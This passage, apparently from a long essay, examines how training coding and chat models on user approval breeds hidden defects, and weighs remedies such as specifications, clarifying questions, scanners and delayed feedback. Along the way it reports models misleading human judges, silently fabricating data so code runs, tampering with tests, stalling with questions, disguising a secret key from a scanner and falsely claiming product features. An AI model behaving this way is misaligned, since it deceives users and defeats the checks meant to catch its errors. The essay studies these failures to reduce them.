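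After the model was trained, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more often correct. The students judged 47.9% of the wrong programs to be right, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they hadn't become lazier. The result resembles deceptive inflation, in which training makes the judge overestimate the outcome more.

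Wen and colleagues trained the programming model with a stand-in for human verdicts. Judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available for each problem. This stand-in had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge tried. Afterward, they could pass all three to five of a judge's tests. They were also more tangled, which made the judges rely on tests even more. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model wrote correct programs more often, and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

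A later replication casts doubt on part of this work. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference.

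The original team replied that hurried human judges also lack information. That fairly describes the shop owner, but it doesn't justify training a model on questions it can't answer. The replication tested only one of the two reward models for the stories and didn't repeat the study with human judges. For the programs, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off and that a strict length limit may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun that training, so the 47.9% figure has been neither confirmed nor refuted. They don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

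Even if the programming result is sound, it comes from small models from 2024 and judges who could read code. People who can't read code might be easier to mislead, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Code that fails silently

Jamie Twiss, who heads a company that builds risk models for lenders, argues in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026) that newer models increasingly write code that runs but does the wrong thing. Twiss thinks the likely cause is training on whether users accept the code.

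Twiss's evidence comes from a short program that loads a table and adds 1 to the values in a column called "index_value". The table has no such column, so the program stops with an error. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No change to the code can supply missing data, so the best response is to point out that the column isn't there, or to write code that helps the user discover this. GPT-4 did something like this in nearly every trial, and GPT-4.1 usually printed a list of the columns that did exist. In all ten trials, GPT-5 added 1 to each row's number and stored the result in a new column, so the program ran without an error but produced meaningless numbers.

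Ten out of ten is too consistent to be chance, so the test shows that GPT-5 handled this request in a way that hides the problem. A user who only runs the program would probably accept the result. But the test used a single, unusual request. Twiss forbade commentary, which ruled out the most natural way to report a missing column. Some of GPT-4's helpful answers came from ignoring that instruction, and GPT-5 may just have followed it. The name "index_value" also makes the row number a reasonable guess, although guessing silently is still risky. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and may behave differently.

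The test does not show the cause. Twiss's educated guess is that as more inexperienced people began to use coding assistants, they accepted code as long as it ran, and the models learned to produce more of it. This explanation is plausible if novices accept invented numbers more often than error messages.

Training without any users can have a similar effect. In the section of *The Verification Horizon* on automatic tests, coding agents looked up existing solutions and tampered with the tests meant to check their work. The share of tasks they solved by such tricks fell from about 29% to under 1% after the team added quality checks and monitoring. A reward for passing tests could favour code that runs, whatever its other faults, just as a novice's approval could. Composer, which did train on live users, learned different tricks, such as asking questions instead of editing.

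To separate the two explanations, a company could train three copies of the same model, one on novices' acceptance, one on programmers' acceptance and one on automatic tests, and then give each copy requests like the one with the missing column. No published study appears to have done this, so Twiss's test is a useful warning about what a model may do with an impossible request, but it isn't evidence that training on novices' acceptance caused the behavior.

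### Outputs that people publish

A company can also train on people's choices without recording them. The JourneyDB dataset, for example, collects the pictures that Midjourney users picked out of four to enlarge. A model trained on it learns from the pictures people picked but not from the ones they passed over. Ferbach and colleagues analyse what happens when this is repeated, with each new model trained on people's favourites among the previous model's outputs, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

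In their analysis, one round can make any output at most *K* times as common if people choose among *K* candidates. For four pictures the limit is a factor of four, the same as for a user who accepts a quarter of what she sees. Over many rounds, the average reward rises towards the highest level that the first model could reach. How fast it rises depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. If *R* is the exponential of an output's reward, each round raises the average of *R* by at least

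*(K − 1)/K × variance of R / highest possible R*

Improvement therefore reduces the variety that further improvement depends on. Eventually, the model produces only the outputs of the first model that people liked best, in the same proportions relative to each other as before.

This result also predicts that hidden defects will be as common in the final model's outputs as they were among the first model's most attractive ones. If 30% of the best-looking booking pages had an exposed database, 30% of the final model's pages would too. A defect found in all the best-looking pages, such as a missing login, would appear in every page the final model produced.

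Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing real data into each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data, while it still earns a higher reward than at the start. In one experiment with small photographs, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows a model producing more and more aeroplanes because the simulated users preferred them. When some of the choices were malicious, adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model.

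These analyses assume that people's tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes drift towards whatever the model produces, which fits the psychological evidence that people often form preferences while choosing. Without real data, almost any kind of output can take over completely if it starts far enough ahead in both the model and people's tastes. That output may not be what people would have preferred at the outset. With a large enough share of real data, the model and people's tastes always reach the same final state, wherever they began.

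The same loop could operate in software. People who build programs with AI publish the versions they accepted, including thousands of applications on GitHub, and the rejected versions usually disappear. A future model trained on public code would then learn from these people's choices, though they never rated anything, and would pick up flaws they never saw. Older code written by people could serve as the real data, but it also has flaws, and its share shrinks as people publish more generated programs.

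## Ways to bring unstated requirements back in

Users end up with fewer defects if the model produces them less often or if users become less likely to accept them. The odds of a defect after acceptance are the odds before acceptance multiplied by the acceptance ratio, so the two improvements multiply. Suppose a better request halves the odds that the shop owner's page has an exposed database, and a scanner then stops four exposed pages in five and no safe ones. The odds fall to a tenth of their original value, and the share of exposed pages drops from 30% to about 4%. This assumes that the better request doesn't mostly prevent the exposures that the scanner would have caught anyway.

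### Saying more in the request

Some requirements are the same for almost every application, so the owner can add them without thinking of them herself. Andročec, who found 51 flaws in six applications built without security instructions, had Claude Code rebuild each one from the same description plus a security section. The section was identical for all six, which included a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. Its instructions included checking who may see what on every request, storing passwords only in scrambled form, keeping secret keys out of the code and never trusting file names supplied by users.

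The second versions had 24 confirmed flaws, compared with 51 in the first versions, and the second version had fewer in every pair. None of the 24 was of critical or high severity, compared with 13 of the 51. Most of the remaining flaws involved minor settings, and some came from the way Andročec packaged all twelve programs.

Andročec generated each version only once, so luck may explain part of the difference in any one pair. But if the section had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, all six would favour it only one time in 64. A bigger concern is that one person confirmed and rated every flaw, since severity is partly a matter of judgement. The wording of the request may also matter, as Andročec cites another test in which short hints about vulnerabilities did little to make agents' code safer.

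*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* also tested several remedies on the flaws it replayed. Nearly all helped to some degree. The most effective were prompting for production-ready code and strengthening the security of the software that runs the agent, but flaws with different causes needed different remedies.

A general security section can reduce hidden defects such as the exposed phone list even if the owner doesn't understand it. Her choices can still undo part of the benefit. If the section cuts the share of pages without a validation check from 20% to 5%, but she is still 1.5 times as likely to accept a page without the check as one with it, about 7% of the pages she accepts will lack the check.

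### A specification for school trips

A general section can't include the rules of a particular shop or school. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a primary-school teacher with no programming background who wrote a detailed specification, in Romanian, for a program to manage school trips. It stated, for example, that a class has 10 to 27 students, that a student can be in only one class a year, and that only students in a class can join its trips. Her co-author, a database expert, added four technical requirements.

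Google AI Studio built the program in about seven minutes. It looked good, used excellent Romanian and came with plausible sample data. The two then spent more than 24 working hours testing it. The expert had built a comparable program by hand from the same document in about four hours.

Some of the defects they found came from rules that the document left out. For example, they could move a class trip to 2030, or to the year 1. In other cases, the program broke rules that the document stated. Students had to be born after 2013 and be at least six years old. The birth-date calendar blocked earlier years, but the program accepted any typed date, even one in the future. The program's summary still listed both rules as implemented.

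Mancas and Mancas conclude that non-programmers can get the programs they need this way without expert help. Their case doesn't show that, because an expert helped with both the document and the testing. Mancas and Mancas were still collecting the bugs to send back to the AI when they published, so we don't know whether the AI could fix them. The document did make the testing easier to plan, since each written rule suggests something to try, such as entering an impossible birth date.

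DAPLab's *why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026) attributes vibe coding failures to agents treating requirements as preferences. It proposes that the system around the agent extract the rules and enforce them, whatever the agent does.

### Requirements that a computer can check

A computer can enforce a rule only if the rule is in a form it can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term in its title for translating informal wishes into that form. Even a simple request can need this translation. Removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. A single test that includes the expected result is enough to specify which is meant.

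Stronger statements of a requirement cover more cases. A test checks one example, a rule built into the program checks every real use, and a mathematical proof covers all possible inputs. For example, the owner could require that no two confirmed bookings share a slot. If the database enforces this rule, it will stop the double booking that occurs once in 200 bookings, which her ten test bookings would probably miss.

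Specifications can also have gaps that experts overlook. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Similarly, a booking page that refuses every customer would satisfy a requirement never to double-book.

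Computers can help find such gaps. Lahiri's method takes examples with known correct results, changes the results and checks whether the specification rejects the altered versions. But someone has to know the correct results, and for a booking page that is the owner. An incomplete specification can still be useful. Checks written by language models caught about one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

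### Approving examples instead of code

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get such examples from the user. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, each consisting of an input and an expected result. The system runs every test on every candidate and looks for a test that about half the candidates pass. It asks the user whether that test's expected result is right, then discards the candidates that contradict the answer. An even split halves the number of candidates whichever way the user answers, so five such questions could reduce 32 candidates to one.

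The shop owner might see a question such as "The shop closes at six. Can a customer book an hour-long repair at half past five?" She can answer without reading code, and she might never have thought to mention this requirement.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers, who had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. Each participant did one task without tests, one in which they approved or rejected two proposed results, and one in which they supplied the results themselves.

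| Method | Correct choices | Reported mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Approving or rejecting results | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Supplying results | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

Approving or rejecting results clearly improved people's choices. The improvement from supplying results and the differences in time could both be due to chance. The tasks were single short functions, and all the participants could program, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for a shop owner with a whole application.

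Users may also approve tests as carelessly as they approve applications. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. When the system proposed 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone correctly agreed. When people had to supply the result themselves, half of them wrote 3. Some of them might have approved 3 if the system had proposed it. On another task, however, everyone who only had to approve or reject the two proposed results noticed that both were wrong.

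One wrong answer discards every correct program. If the owner answers each question correctly 90% of the time, the correct program has a 59% chance of remaining after five questions. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question. They also ran a larger test with simulated users who always answered correctly, so real users would gain less than its results show. On one set of small problems, a version of GPT-4 went from 67% correct to 82% after one question and 84% after five.

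The method works best on requirements that only some candidates meet. If every candidate page allows double bookings, a test for double bookings can't distinguish between them, so the system ranks that test last. This is a serious gap, because some requests produce the same flaw almost every time.

### Questions about what the user wants

A model can also ask about preferences before it produces anything. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 388 people. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences, while others spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, which could be open-ended, yes-or-no, or about specific examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions in new cases, such as which articles they would read or which email addresses a website should accept.

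The questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when speed was also considered. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all the domains, though the difference was not always statistically significant. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some people's rules contradicted their later decisions. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This fits Slovic's evidence that people often form preferences only when they have to choose, and it suggests that examples can correct a specification its author got wrong.

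Questions help with whole programs too. In the experiment with Upwork commissions, Li and colleagues let nine models question a simulated client before starting, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects. The models still gave wrong answers about roughly 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The client also had the complete requirements to hand, whereas the owner would have to work out some of her answers on the spot.

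Real clients reveal some of their requirements late. In the Upwork conversations behind these tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. Questions may also help less with prohibitions than with features. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with incomplete instructions, estimates that clarification mainly helps agents complete tasks and only slightly reduces constraint violations. For the owner, questions would then help more with getting the right calendar than with keeping strangers from seeing the phone numbers.

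### Making the steps visible

Another approach is to give the user more to inspect without changing the request. Virk and Liu's clearer steps made one flaw much easier to notice, though only that one. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues built *ColDeco*, a more elaborate tool for spreadsheets. It describes a generated calculation in plain language and can split it into *helper columns*, which show intermediate results. It also groups rows that the calculation handles the same way and displays one example from each group.

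Suppose a formula builds people's initials from their first, middle and last names. The first rows look right, but the grouped view includes a person with no middle name, for whom the formula gives no initials. The helper columns show that the calculation fails at the middle name. In a table with thousands of rows, a user who only skims the top would easily miss this error.

The researchers asked 24 spreadsheet users to judge two correct calculations and two with bugs that affected only a few rows. Everyone had the descriptions and the grouped rows, but each person had the helper columns for only half the tasks. They judged the correct calculations accurately in 43 of 48 attempts and the faulty ones in only 20 of 48, with another 16 running past the seven-minute limit.

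The helper columns didn't measurably help people find errors. On one of the faulty calculations, two of twelve people with the columns diagnosed the problem correctly, compared with seven of twelve without them. The gap may be due to chance, or the columns may have been confusing, since users had to split this calculation four times to reach the bug. People still rated the columns 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether the tool helped.

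No group worked entirely without the tool, so the study can't show how much its other features helped. Most participants were also fairly experienced programmers. Tools of this kind can reveal faulty rules and rare cases if the user's own data contain such a case, but not a requirement nobody has thought of, because the missing step doesn't appear in any column.

### Checking before the user chooses

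A tool can also reject flawed versions before the user sees them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 booking pages have an exposed database, and an automatic scanner blocks 80% of those and mistakenly blocks 10% of the safe ones. Then 60 exposed pages and 630 safe ones get through, so the share of exposed pages falls from 30% to about 9%. The owner can still choose by colours and buttons.

Some tools already include such checks. Lovable, for example, has a security scan that uses language models to find problems and can fix them automatically (Waseem et al., 2025, *Vibe Coding in Practice: Flow, Technical Debt, and Guidelines for Sustainable Use*). *VibeGuard* (2026) checks a project for packaging and configuration mistakes just before publication. It was developed in response to an incident in which a published version of Claude Code included about 512,000 lines of its own source code. Ordinary tests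 of whether the program works wouldn't catch a mistake like that.

Every checker misses some defects, and those can become the new hidden ones. Andročec examined the twelve applications with several methods, which found largely different flaws. Of the 75 confirmed flaws, code scanners alone found 28, automatic probes of the running program alone found 24, and testing by hand alone found 11. Only 12 were found by more than one method. The worst flaw let an attacker log in as any user, and only testing by hand confirmed it. The most severe automatic alert was a false alarm.

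If the owner takes a clean scan as proof that her page is safe, she may put more sensitive data on it. A tool that keeps revising the code until the scan finds nothing can also hide a flaw from the scanner instead of removing it. In one of the audited projects, an agent had disguised a secret key with a Caesar cipher, and a scanner that looks for such keys might not recognize it.

A second AI model could check for more kinds of problems than a fixed scanner. In Hu and colleagues' drawing experiment, an AI selector did as well as human selectors when people gave the instructions, but it had a reference picture to compare the results with. A model checking the booking page has no such reference unless someone writes a specification. Without one, it can check for common security flaws, but not whether the page accounts for the shop being closed on Sundays.

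### Counting approval later

The last remedy changes when a company counts a user's approval. It is mainly useful for training, because it comes too late to help the owner choose her first page. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' details. The team scored no purchase as 0 and an unsuitable purchase as −1, and scored a suitable purchase by how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

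Training on ratings given right after the conversation made customers more satisfied, but their average score for real benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. In a second version, the judge saw a simulated purchase and its outcome before giving a rating, and satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The judge during training was another language model, but an online study with people also favoured the second version.

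This works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more attractively. A company could do something similar with booking pages by simulating a month of customers, including two who want the same slot, and showing the owner what happened. The simulation could also include a stranger who downloads customers' phone numbers, which the owner might never find out about in real life, but someone has to think of including that.

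Real delayed signals don't depend on anyone's imagination, but they are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues suggest that a company could use next-day returns to a chatbot as a signal. A shop owner who returns to her coding tool may be pleased with it, or she may need to repair her page. A day is also too short for most double bookings to show up. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgements repeatedly as consequences emerge, because a single judgement at the time of use can be misleading.

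### When answering takes longer than trying again

Waiting and automatic checks take little of the owner's time, but questions and specifications take more. In the earlier comparison, she could spend at most two minutes on a specification before regenerating became quicker. If each question takes her half a minute, she can answer four before trying another version seems faster.

The choice of questions therefore matters. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) first drops questions that are irrelevant or already answered. For each remaining question, it generates programs based on two plausible answers and asks the question only if the programs behave differently. An earlier system, ClarifyGPT, also looked for differences between programs but asked many unnecessary questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that typical users must be able to answer the questions. The owner can say whether a customer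 may cancel on the day of the repair, but probably not which rules her database should enforce for each row. A company that trains a model to ask questions also has to avoid rewarding it for putting off work, a mistake Cursor made with Composer.

Asking a question is useful only if people would answer it differently, as Li and colleagues point out in their study of preferences. Hardly any shop owner wants strangers to read customers' phone numbers, so a tool can protect the numbers without asking. It can save its questions for things that vary from shop to shop, such as Sunday opening.
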